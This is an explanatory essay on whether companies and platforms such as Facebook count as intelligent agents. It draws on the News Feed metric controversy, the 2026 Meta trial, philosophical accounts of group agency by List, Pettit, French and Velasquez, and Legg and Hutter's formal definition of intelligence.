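# Are companies and platforms intelligent agents? The dispute over intelligence and efficiency at one task

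## What does it mean to call a company or a platform intelligent?

Some scientists, fiction writers and political theorists argue that companies are artificial intelligences, and that they have been running much of the world for a long time. A company, they say, pursues profit the way people fear a runaway AI would pursue its goal, regardless of the harm to everyone else. Other writers extend the argument to platforms, online services such as Facebook and YouTube that choose which of their users' posts or videos to show to whom. Opponents reply that something can be extremely good at making money or holding attention without being intelligent. Both sides use "agent" and "intelligent" loosely.

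In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a change to the News Feed, the scroll of posts that each user sees. "I'm changing the goal I give our product teams," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2018). The teams were to stop concentrating on relevant content and help people have "more meaningful social interactions". The company turned this goal into a points system, which *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes from internal documents. A "like" earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers for whether the people involved were friends, members of a group or strangers. The software then ordered each feed to produce as many points as it could.

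On the company's own numbers, the change worked. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, but comments declined more slowly and daily user numbers mostly improved. Yet when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse. Company researchers found publishers and political parties turning to outrage because it drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its output, and blamed the new ranking. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares, and in spring 2020 the company did so for civic and health information. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then took a broader version to Zuckerberg. She told colleagues he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for "meaningful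 social interactions", which the points measured.

Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, and the documents do not disprove this. They are good evidence for the narrower claim that employees saw harm, said so, and lost the argument when the remedy risked lowering the company's target metric.

The facts so far fit two descriptions of these events. In one, an intelligent agent with a bad goal learned what makes people react, found out about the damage and carried on. In the other, executives had a tool, a formula that adds up points, and decided to keep it.

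### Goals, metrics and two meanings of "narrow"

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A metric is a number, such as profit or time spent, that an organisation or program tries to raise. People choose metrics to stand in for goals, but a metric can rise without bringing the goal any closer. Zuckerberg's announced goal was closer bonds between friends and better well-being, but the metric counted comments, whether furious or kind. Hagey and Horwitz also found a less public motive in the documents, which was to stop a decline in engagement (commenting, sharing and the like) that the company's analysts could never explain.

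An optimiser is any process that steers outcomes towards a high score on some measure, whether or not it thinks. The News Feed's ranking software was one, though that leaves open whether the feed is intelligent. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of the software, also called it an optimisation when he defended the company, telling reporters that "like any optimization" it would get exploited in some ways.

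"Narrow" causes more confusion, because it can describe a system's goal or its ability. A narrow goal leaves out most of what people value. Narrow ability is competence at one task or a few, while general ability is competence across many different tasks, including new ones. A swindler with many skills, for example, has a narrow goal and general ability. People who complain about platforms usually object to a narrow goal, while people who deny that platforms are intelligent usually point to narrow ability. Both can be right about the same platform, and in much of the dispute each side answers points the other did not make.

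### Agent, intelligent, superintelligent

Writers who compare companies with AI often conflate three claims: that a company is an agent, that it is intelligent, and that it is a superintelligence. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, makes the most careful argument for the first two in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything that one can view "as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on it through actuators, such as hands, motors or a computer's screen.

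Kuipers argues that companies are intelligent agents. They have goals, make plans and spend resources to carry them out. They also have knowledge, some of it in databases and memos but most of it in the minds and skills of their members. They draw inferences, partly through business processes and partly through individual decisions, which suitable colleagues check against the company's goals and values before anyone acts on them. Companies are also artificial, because the state creates them through a legal agreement. In slides with the same title, Kuipers therefore calls a company "an artificially intelligent agent -- an AI".

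Kuipers uses Apple to answer the objection that a company's actions are just those of the people who work there. In 1985 Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, which he argues could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He grants that the firing can also be seen as office politics among senior managers, but he regards that politics as the mechanism by which the company decides, much as competing signals among neurons settle what a brain does. He says the agency of a tiny company, however, is indistinguishable from that of its creators, and in his slides he answers "Only partly" to the question of whether a company's intelligence is distinct from that of the humans in it. Philosophers have long debated whether organisations of this sort are group agents, with beliefs and goals that do not reduce in any simple way to those of their members, and the Jobs example does not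 settle the question.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "agent" to "intelligent." Russell and Norvig deliberately define an agent broadly enough to include a program that receives keystrokes and displays text. In the passage Kuipers quotes, they reserve "intelligent" for *successful* agents built on principles of rationality. Kuipers shows that companies plan and solve problems, but not how well they do it or across how many kinds of problem. Most accounts of intelligence would require that information before calling a company intelligent.

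A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If companies met that standard, they would be a preview of the most feared kind of AI. Large companies do many things that no single person could, but Kuipers, who has the best-known textbook on his side, does not claim that they are superintelligent. He thinks that companies lack imagination, the ability to envision a state of affairs that does not yet exist, and that individual humans are far better than any company at innovative design. He also thinks that companies are probably not conscious.

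### What "Facebook" refers to

With platforms, it is also often unclear what the speaker is referring to. "Facebook" may mean the recommendation system, the software that orders content for each user, usually by their predicted reactions. It may also mean the company, with its staff, managers and shareholders, or the software, company and users together, each reacting to the others.

Indignity's *Mark Zuckerberg Does Not Control Facebook*, a satirical 2021 column in the voice of "The Machines", treats the three as one for comic effect. Zuckerberg had wanted his company to steer 50 million people towards Covid-19 vaccines, but opponents of vaccination swamped the comments under health organisations' posts. In the column, Facebook answers him in the words of a film computer, "I'm sorry, Mark, I'm afraid I can't do that." Yet it was a crowd of users who got in his way, on a platform the company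 had built to reward comments, and not the staff or the ranking software. The column later calls humans "merely a medium, like computer servers," through which Facebook spreads, and there "Facebook" can only mean the staff, software and users together.

The News Feed case looks different when sorted in the same way. The software ranked posts by predicted reactions, while Facebook's staff received the surveys and warning memos. The staff knew about the harm, but party workers wrote the angry posts, having learnt from experience what got seen. (In Spain they told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to, but "you use what works".) Saying that "the platform knew it was making people angry and did it anyway" combines the staff's knowledge, the software's action and anger that came in large part from users. If any single agent both knew and acted, it was the company, because people at one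 of its meetings had both the warnings and the power to change the ranking. Calling the recommendation system an intelligent agent requires a separate argument about the software.

### From Hobbes to the Meta trial

People compared institutions to artificial creatures long before computers existed. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes asks why, if life is only a motion of limbs, we should not say that clockwork automata have an artificial life. The state, he continues, "is but an artificial man", with sovereignty for a soul, officials for joints, reward and punishment for nerves, and counsellors for memory. He calls equity and laws "an artificial reason and will". Hobbes meant this as praise, since people build the artificial man to protect themselves. Later uses of the comparison mostly expressed the worry that such a creature might serve some other end.

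Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, stated that worry explicitly in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He wrote of "machines of flesh and blood", by which he meant bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. He argued that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are alive. He compared the danger to the story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as consolation for his son's death at the factory. A machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions just as literally, and one that can learn need not decide as its makers would have. Wiener was concerned that people would hand over decisions without having asked the right question, and he did not need to call organisations intelligent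 to make that point.

Kuipers (2012) put the comparison in the terms of AI research, and in December 2017 two science fiction writers brought it to a wide audience. Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Germany, called companies "very old, very slow" AIs that share an implicit goal of generating revenue, whatever they make or sell. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, applied the idea to the technology industry. In a line quoted by Salon (2017), he wrote that the superintelligent AI the industry fears was "a devil in their own image". Neither writer was endorsing that fear. Stross spends several minutes of the talk dismissing the prospect of self-improving, human-like AI, and Kuipers also thinks the risk of a robot takeover is "very small". Many of the people who made the comparison wanted to shift attention from future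 machines to present companies.

In *The Handover* (2023), the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman treats states and companies as artificial agents to which people gave up control centuries ago. He is more guarded than Stross or Chiang, and describes companies and states as "both like and unlike AIs" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). The Publishers Weekly review describes his "artificial persons" as having superhuman capacities. That is a much weaker claim than superintelligence, since a crane also has a superhuman capacity.

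A metric can determine what a company does even if nobody there cares about it for its own sake. In August 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, began hearing a case in which four states accused Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, of designing its platforms to addict children and hiding this from the public. A former Meta data scientist, George Volichenko, testified about "Take a Break", an Instagram feature that prompts a ten-minute pause after a long session. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that only about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up such features. Staff considered switching the tool on by default, but the company refused because doing so would hurt its core metrics. Volichenko explained that if the numbers dropped, several levels of managers would each have had to explain the drop to the level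 above.

### What hangs on the answer

Responsibility is the first thing at stake. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) quotes Virginia's attorney general as saying that Meta "intentionally deceived the public". This attributes an intention to the company, and intentions require knowledge. ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026) describes the trial in Oakland, where a lawyer for the states pressed Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, on whether employees had kept research from him to reduce his legal exposure. Mosseri said he had never encouraged this. If employees had withheld the research, it is not obvious whether Meta would have known what it showed. The company called the claims unsubstantiated, and the settlement, with 47 states, ended the trial before the jury could decide.

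Treating a company as an agent allows the law to punish it, but can also excuse the people responsible. Indignity's column presents Zuckerberg as "the agent of Facebook", someone following orders that are not human, which makes it easier for a chief executive to avoid blame. Wiener had warned against shifting one's responsibility to a machine. Kuipers argues that a company cannot feel shame or guilt, so "taking responsibility" cannot mean the same thing for a company as for a person. He suggests finding ways to make companies draw on the conscience of the people inside them.

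The right regulation also depends on the diagnosis. The settlement mostly prescribes features: a hard cap on children's daily time, no push notifications during school hours, and limits on the display of "like" counts. If a platform is a tool with bad settings, changing the settings is the right repair. If the company is a capable agent whose goal stays the same, we should expect its managers to find other ways to raise the same metrics, and perhaps to treat the $17 billion penalty, about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue, as a business cost. And if part of the problem is what users and political parties have learnt to post, neither changing the settings nor penalizing the company will fully address it.

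Some people worry that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Companies have existed for centuries without causing either, and one can read their record as reassurance about AI or as an early warning. How strongly it supports either reading depends on which of the three claims is true. If companies were superintelligences, humanity would already have long and highly relevant experience of living with them. If they are agents of roughly human ability, we may still learn from their history about narrow goals and how hard it is to correct a powerful organisation, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent is far cleverer than everyone trying to restrain it. Runciman wants societies to adapt the checks they have placed on governments and companies to AI, according to TUM (2024), the Munich university that announced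 a lecture by him. That advice assumes that AI will resemble governments and companies closely enough for those checks to work.

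## Is a company an agent in its own right?

Kuipers used the firing of Steve Jobs to distinguish Apple from its founder. This example will not persuade someone who doubts that companies are agents at all, because it shows only that a company differs from its most powerful member. To persuade them, one has to show that the company's beliefs, goals and acts are something more than those of all its members taken together.

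The American philosopher Peter French tried to do this in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He pointed to what he called a company's internal decision structure, which consists of an organisation chart and a set of rules. The chart shows the posts in the company and who answers to whom. The rules are for recognising when an act by people in those posts counts as a decision of the company. Fourie (2026) describes the effect in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* as a "subordination and synthesis" of what individuals intend and do into a single corporate decision.

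Suppose three directors vote to build a factory. One wants the bonus that comes with growth, another owes the builder a favour, and the third believes the sales forecast. The minutes record that the factory serves the company's policy of expanding abroad. On French's account, this event has two true descriptions. Three people raised their hands for unrelated motives, and the company decided to build a factory for a reason that appears in its policy and perhaps in the mind of only one director. The second description applies only because the company has a decision-making structure, so the same people raising their hands at a dinner party would not have made a company decision.

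This depends on the structure actually shaping the company's decisions. Critics soon objected that decisions in companies often take a route that no chart shows, and a chart that did show it might describe only people bargaining. French explains well how a company can have an official reason, but the reason recorded in the minutes may be a pretext that motivated no one.

### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act

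In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit first set out general conditions for being an agent, then asked whether any organisation meets them. List restates the three conditions in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An agent has states that represent how things are, which play the part of beliefs. It also has motivating states, which encode how it would like things to be, and it can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. In List's example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants a cup, so he goes there.

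An airline can meet the same conditions. Its planning department forecasts that fuel will become more expensive, and the managers adopt the forecast, so everyone who draws up a budget has to use it, even those who privately think it is wrong. Because the board has also set a limit on costs, the airline buys next year's fuel now. The forecast counts as the airline's belief because new evidence can change it and because, together with the cost limit, it leads to the purchase. This reasoning is an example of functionalism, the philosophical view that something is a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. List concludes that agency can run on at least three kinds of "hardware": biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in organisations.

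A sceptic will answer that "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" is just shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend. List replies in two steps. First, social scientists cannot make sense of how some organisations behave without treating them as agents. The economic theory of the firm applies the standard model of a rational chooser to companies, and theorists of international relations apply it to states. Second, if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without crediting it with some property, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. So we have a provisional reason to think that companies are agents.

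The argument does not make every crowd an agent. Assuming that the pedestrians on a street share a goal does not help explain what they do. List also excludes workers on strike, who act together but each decide for themselves. But he counts a company as an agent even if its members fight bitterly over its direction, as long as we need to treat the whole as an agent to explain what it does.

The argument is weakest at the word "cannot". Economists often model a company as a single chooser, but many of them mean this less literally than List needs. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman compared firms that behave as if they maximised their returns to leaves that grow as if each were seeking the most sunlight, and he did not think that leaves have goals. Other economists explain a company's behaviour through its contracts and what each manager stands to gain. It is easier to show that treating companies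 as agents is convenient than that it is necessary, but convenience supports a weaker conclusion.

### Three directors and a safety device

List and Pettit have another argument, which relies on logic rather than on the habits of economists. A hypothetical board of three directors must decide whether to buy a safety device. All three agree that the company should buy it if, and only if, the danger is serious and the device would work. They vote as follows.

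| | The danger is serious | The device would work | So we buy it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. Director 2 doubts that the device would work and Director 3 doubts that the danger is serious, so both vote against buying it. But if the board takes the majority view on every question, it holds that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the company should not buy it, which violates a principle every director accepts. Pettit named this the discursive dilemma. In 1986, the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the same problem in courts, where three judges may each reason soundly about whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it, and still be inconsistent as a group.

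One could suspect that the trouble lies with majority voting and that a cleverer procedure would avoid it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that none does if it has to meet a few modest-looking conditions. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, sets them out as four:

- Universal domain: the procedure must cope with every combination of consistent and complete individual opinions.
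- Collective rationality: the group's own opinions must come out consistent, and complete in the sense that the group accepts either each statement or its denial.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which opinion.
- Systematicity: the group's view on a statement depends only on what the members think of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The theorem covers any group of two or more people who must judge two separate statements and a third that combines them, such as "both are true". For such a group, no procedure satisfies all four conditions.

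The proof for the three directors is short. By anonymity and systematicity, the board's verdict on a statement can depend only on how many directors accept it, and the same number must lead to the same verdict for every statement. When two directors accept a statement, one accepts its denial, and the board has to accept exactly one of the pair. So the board either accepts whatever gets two votes and rejects whatever gets one, or it does the reverse. Given the votes in the table, majority rule accepts the two premises and rejects the conclusion. The reverse rule rejects both premises, which have two votes each, and accepts the conclusion, which has one. Both results are contradictory, and no other rule is possible. A similar pattern of votes defeats any larger board with an odd number of members. A board with an even number can fail more simply, because a tie gives a statement and its denial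 the same number of votes and therefore the same verdict.

Dropping anonymity does not help much. List reports a later theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees, which shows that the only procedures that meet the other three conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the opinions of one fixed person.

Real boards do reach coherent decisions, so they must be giving something up. List and Pettit describe several ways of doing it. Members can talk until their opinions converge enough to avoid the awkward pattern. A group can hand authority to one person or a few, as shareholders implicitly do with directors. It can leave some questions open, or it can give some questions priority, voting on the premises and letting the conclusion follow. A board that votes on the premises buys the device, though two of its three directors voted not to. It could also stick with the majority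 against buying and overturn the vote on one of the premises, declaring that the danger is not so serious after all. To have a consistent view on every question in the table, the company has to go against most of its directors on at least one of them.

In List and Pettit's own example, the group's decision differs even more from its members' views. The workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so every premise passes by two votes to one. If the company decides by voting on the premises, it makes a sacrifice that all three owners think it should not make.

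The problem also arises when organisations decide linked questions at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. By then its earlier promises have largely fixed the answer, whatever its members now prefer. A board that raises the dividend in January and the research budget in June may be in the same position when someone proposes a new plant in September.

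The theorem refutes one simple form of the shorthand view, on which "the company believes that the danger is serious" just means that most of its directors believe it. But it does not show that the company's views are independent of its people's. List accepts that the members' views, together with the procedure, determine the group's, though in a roundabout way that one cannot follow question by question. A verdict that no voter shares is not a sign of a mind either, since a spreadsheet that counted the votes on each premise and applied the agreed principle would also produce one. And the theorem has little relevance where a company settles questions by authority. If the founder's opinion decides every question, the company's views are consistent because the founder's are, and we can explain them by looking at the founder.

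### Judging from the outside

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that one can apply without looking inside an organisation. We can predict what some things, such as volcanoes, will do from physics alone. For others, it is more useful to assume that the thing has beliefs and goals, work out what it ought to do given those, and predict that it will do it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an agent in the sense at issue, and that there is no further fact to discover.

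Facebook's handling of its feed is a small test of treating a company as an agent. Suppose the company wants its "meaningful social interactions" points, believes that boosting widely reshared posts helps produce them, and also wants to avoid a scandal over false health information. We would then expect it to remove the boost where the risk of scandal is greatest and keep it elsewhere, unless removing it turned out to have little effect on the points. This is close to what happened. The assumption that the company wants to keep its metrics up also fits its decision not to turn on Instagram's "Take a Break" by default for teenagers.

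These predictions were made after the event, which makes them easier to get right. The motives of individuals also explain both decisions. "Zuckerberg wanted the points" explains the first as well as "Facebook wanted the points" does, and managers' dread of having to explain a fall in the numbers accounts for the second. This isn't a problem for Dennett, because his test is only whether treating the company as an agent predicts it well, and two ways of predicting can both succeed. It matters more to List, whose argument requires the company-level description to be indispensable. List also disagrees with Dennett about what successful prediction would prove. He thinks our being able to interpret a thing as an agent is good evidence that it has the three kinds of state and capacity described above, but that having them is what makes it an agent.

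Describing the company as an agent is useful when its people change. A fuel supplier who knows how an airline has bought fuel for ten years can make a sensible guess about next year without knowing the name of the new finance director. The description is less useful when one part of a company undoes the work of another, as when Facebook set out to promote vaccination while its comment sections filled with opponents of it. Some companies are therefore more predictable as agents than others, and more predictable on some matters than on others. Very simple systems can also pass the test, which Dennett was willing to apply even to a thermostat.

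### The case that only people act

Fourie considers the work of Manuel Velasquez, an American business ethicist, the strongest sustained objection to French. In a 1983 paper, Velasquez argued that actions always begin in a company's members, whose intentions the company may shape and carry out, and never in the company itself. He reasoned that an action in the full sense needs someone who both forms the intention and moves their own body to carry it out, and the only bodies in a company belong to the people who work there.

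In 2003 Velasquez distinguished more sharply between the intrinsic intentions of human beings and the "as-if" intentions of groups. He argued that people have intrinsic intentions because each has a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally occur, and that groups have no such intentions, though we attribute intentions to them in two ways. Sometimes we do so by analogy, because the group behaves rather as a person would. At other times someone with authority stipulates that we should treat the group as if it had intentions, as the law often does.

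Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by different routes. David Rönnegard, in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), holds that companies lack the capacity to intend, and that believers in corporate moral agency mistake a useful legal fiction for a fact. Kirk Ludwig, in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017), tries to show how sentences about institutions can be true even though every agent involved is a human being. When a spokeswoman reads out a statement, the company has announced something, because the people concerned accept an arrangement under which her words count as the company's. Ludwig thinks the only agents here are the spokeswoman and the people who accept the arrangement.

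Michael Bratman likewise explains shared action through individual plans rather than a group mind. Each person intends to do their part and expects the others to do theirs. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose experiments examine how people come to align their intentions. If this alignment explains the joint behaviour, there is no need to posit an extra agent. This explanation suits two people carrying a piano better than a bank with 100,000 employees, most of whom have never met and many of whom could not describe its plans.

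The law doesn't settle whether a company is an agent. A company can own property, make contracts and stand trial in its own name, but lawyers have never agreed on what that means. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, describes three theories. The aggregate theory treats a company as a set of people who agree to act as one for convenience, and the fiction theory treats it as something the state creates that exists only in law. Only the realist theory gives it interests and an identity of its own, and Chesterman finds it more popular with theorists than with judges. He says that a company's decisions "can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders". Legal systems have also granted personhood to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand, so a legal person need not be able to make plans.

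List argues that the objection that only people act confuses contributing to an act with being the one whose act it is. The members of a company contribute to what it does, and it could do nothing without them. But a clerk who processes a form may help a bank evict a family without knowing that the family exists. In List's view, members are responsible for what a company does only to the extent that they knowingly carried it out, authorised it, or designed the organisation that did it.

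He supports this with a disaster that Pettit had used before him. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found the company's safety procedures terrible at every level, and one commentator described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. After long legal proceedings, nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. If only individuals can be culprits, some of the blame can't be assigned to anyone. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) uses this to support holding companies liable as such, in criminal as well as civil law.

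That is a persuasive argument about what to do, but it supports the claim that the ferry company was an agent less than it seems to, because wanting somebody to blame is not evidence that somebody is to blame. An earthquake that kills 200 people also leaves us with no culprit. List recognizes this and says the two cases differ because the harm at sea came from the actions of a group agent. But Velasquez denies that a group agent caused the harm, and the sinking alone cannot show that one did.

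Much of the remaining disagreement is about consciousness. Kuipers thinks that companies are probably not conscious but calls them agents anyway. Velasquez thinks that they have no conscious mind and so have intentions only in a figurative sense. The two could agree on every fact about how a company takes in information, chooses a plan and carries it out, and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Anyone who accepts Velasquez's standard should also refuse to call a program an agent, however capable, until there is reason to think it conscious. List's weaker notion is more useful for the questions that usually prompt the comparison with AI, such as whether a system will pursue its goal despite obstacles, because a system can do that whether or not it is conscious. This is a reason to choose List's definition for those questions, but it does not refute Velasquez, who was asking about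 blame.

### What people mean when they say that a company wants something

List treats the way we talk about organisations as evidence for realism, while his opponents say everybody knows such talk is shorthand. Researchers can study what speakers have in mind.

In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., on a seven-point scale from "sounds weird" to "sounds natural". Some sentences credited Acme with a belief, an intention or a decision, such as deciding to adopt a new marketing plan. Others credited it with an experience, such as great joy. People found the first kind natural and most of the second kind odd, and every sentence about thinking or deciding scored higher than every sentence about feeling. In a further study, some people judged whether Acme could be "upset" about a court ruling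 and others whether it could be "feeling upset", which sounded much stranger. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily attribute thoughts to companies but not conscious experience, perhaps because a company lacks the right kind of body.

In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects* (2010), Adam Arico pointed out that the two sentences being compared differed by more than the word "feeling", because only the one with "upset" mentioned the court ruling. When he added such context to sentences about a company's feelings, they sounded more acceptable. In a paper published the same year, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared respondents in the United States and Hong Kong. They found that those in Hong Kong were less reluctant to attribute feelings to groups, which suggests that the reluctance may be partly cultural.

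Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols made a more damaging criticism in *Thinking Things and Feeling Things* (2013). A person who rates "Acme Corp. believes that its profits will rise" as natural may take the sentence to be about the people at Acme, just as "the family has flu" is about the family's members, and may not be ascribing a belief to Acme itself. Their studies suggested that people often read sentences about groups this way, including sentences about beliefs. If so, the ratings are weak evidence about whether anyone thinks companies have minds, and the shorthand view gains some support as an account of what speakers mean.

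Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues, including Knobe, reported evidence on the other side in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents* (2014). In their first experiment, people sometimes ascribed a mental state to a group but not to any of its members, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were only talking about the members. In the second, the researchers scanned people's brains while they read about what individuals and groups were thinking, or predicted what those individuals and groups would do. The regions usually active when we think about another person's mind responded about as strongly to groups as to individuals.

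So ordinary speakers probably do both, depending on the sentence and the setting. This may affect how a jury understands the claim that a company deceived the public. It is also evidence against the view that everybody means such talk as shorthand. But the scanner results concern what happens in the observer, and people also use their knowledge of minds to make sense of cartoon triangles chasing each other round a screen. Even a survey in which everyone said that Acme has beliefs would not settle the dispute between Velasquez and List, because both already know how people talk and disagree about what makes the talk true.

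### An agent, but how clever?

List's view of companies leads easily to the claim that they are AIs. He himself suggests that we can view group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence in which the hardware is social. He concedes in a footnote that people are the working parts of a company, whereas they design an AI system and switch it on, after which it may run with little help from them. To change a company's decision, one has to change what some people in it do, and they may refuse.

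This gives only limited support to the writers who say that AI has been with us for centuries, because List's standard for AI is low. His examples range from driverless cars down to navigation devices and "sophisticated vending machines". He separates such specialised systems from "strong" AI, which would match the flexibility and generality of human intelligence, and he doesn't claim in his argument for group agency that companies are strong AI.

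More recent work tends to distinguish kinds of agency instead of asking whether a thing has it. Fourie sorts agents by whether their agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He regards only three as uncontroversial, and one of these is the company as a collective, non-human, legal agent. This explains some of the misunderstanding in the older debate, since someone can deny that a company is guilty in the way a murderer is and still accept that it can sign a lease. Legal status also comes in degrees. A newborn child and a company both have legal personhood, because they can hold rights, but only the company has what Fourie calls legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties by its own acts.

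Fourie also discusses accounts that measure capacities. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed three in 2004: a system and its environment act on each other, the system can change its state without an outside prompt, and it can change the rules by which it changes. A company that rewrites its own procedures does all three. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2026) profile AI systems on scales of autonomy, power to affect the world, complexity of goals, and generality. A stricter school ties agency to life. It requires an agent to mark out its own boundary, set its own norms of survival, and actively regulate its dealings with its surroundings. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros deny on these grounds that current language models are agents. A company would be a difficult case for them because it can go bankrupt, which resembles a norm of survival, but courts and contracts set much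 of its boundary.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate generality separately from autonomy and power. This matters for the question of intelligence because a system can score high on autonomy and power while being able to do very little else. List and Pettit's three conditions allow this. They require an agent to have beliefs, but the beliefs need not be true or cover many subjects, and the rationality in their theorem is logical consistency. The board that votes on its premises and buys the safety device has a coherent view, but if both majorities were mistaken, the danger does not exist and the device does not work. The company that operated the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could not run a ferry safely, even though on List's account it had beliefs, goals and the means to act on them.

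## How do definitions of intelligence treat a system that does one thing well?

On List's account, the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* was an agent that did its main job badly. Other systems do one job very well and are useless at everything else. Whether they count as intelligent depends on the definition, and several researchers have proposed definitions precise enough to calculate with. Four examples show how these definitions differ: a thermostat, the software that ranks posts in Facebook's feed, a company such as an airline, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

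### Success across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what experts' definitions of intelligence have in common, and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so a board game, a heated room and a market all count. They turned the idea into a formula:

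Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The letter π stands for the agent and μ for an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. The agent's "universal intelligence" is the sum of its weighted expected rewards over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

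Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

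A toy example with three environments shows what the formula does to specialists. In the switch game, the agent earns its reward by pressing a switch whenever a light comes on. The others are a card game and chess. (A description of real chess would be much longer, so its weight would be much smaller than this.)

| | Switch game (weight 1/2) | Card game (weight 1/4) | Chess (weight 1/8) | Weighted total |
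| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Chess specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Switch specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The generalist is mediocre at everything but scores three and a half times as much as the chess specialist. The switch specialist, which can do only one trivial thing, scores higher than both. If we swap the weights of chess and the switch game, the chess specialist scores highest with 0.5, the generalist still scores 0.4375, and the switch specialist falls to 0.125.

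A specialist usually scores lower under the full formula than in this example, because the formula also counts a great many other simple environments. Legg and Hutter work out that Deep Blue's score would be very low. They rank it below a crude program that records how much reward followed each action after each observation and usually repeats the best action. That program would play terrible chess but would get some reward in almost any environment, while Deep Blue would miss even obvious patterns outside chess. They also point out that if the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have needed its engineers to adapt it.

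A thermostat is even less flexible than Deep Blue, but it could score higher because its one task takes far fewer bits to describe than chess does. The feed-ranking software does better than a fixed rule because it learns from users' reactions and adjusts when their tastes change, but it can only sort posts. An airline can open a hotel, fight a lawsuit or design a loyalty scheme as well as fly planes, so it would presumably score far above the other three. The formula uses only an agent's actions and rewards, so it doesn't matter that people do the airline's thinking. It also doesn't matter that the airline cares only about profit, as long as the tester pays it for succeeding, because the score measures the breadth of an agent's abilities and not of its goals.

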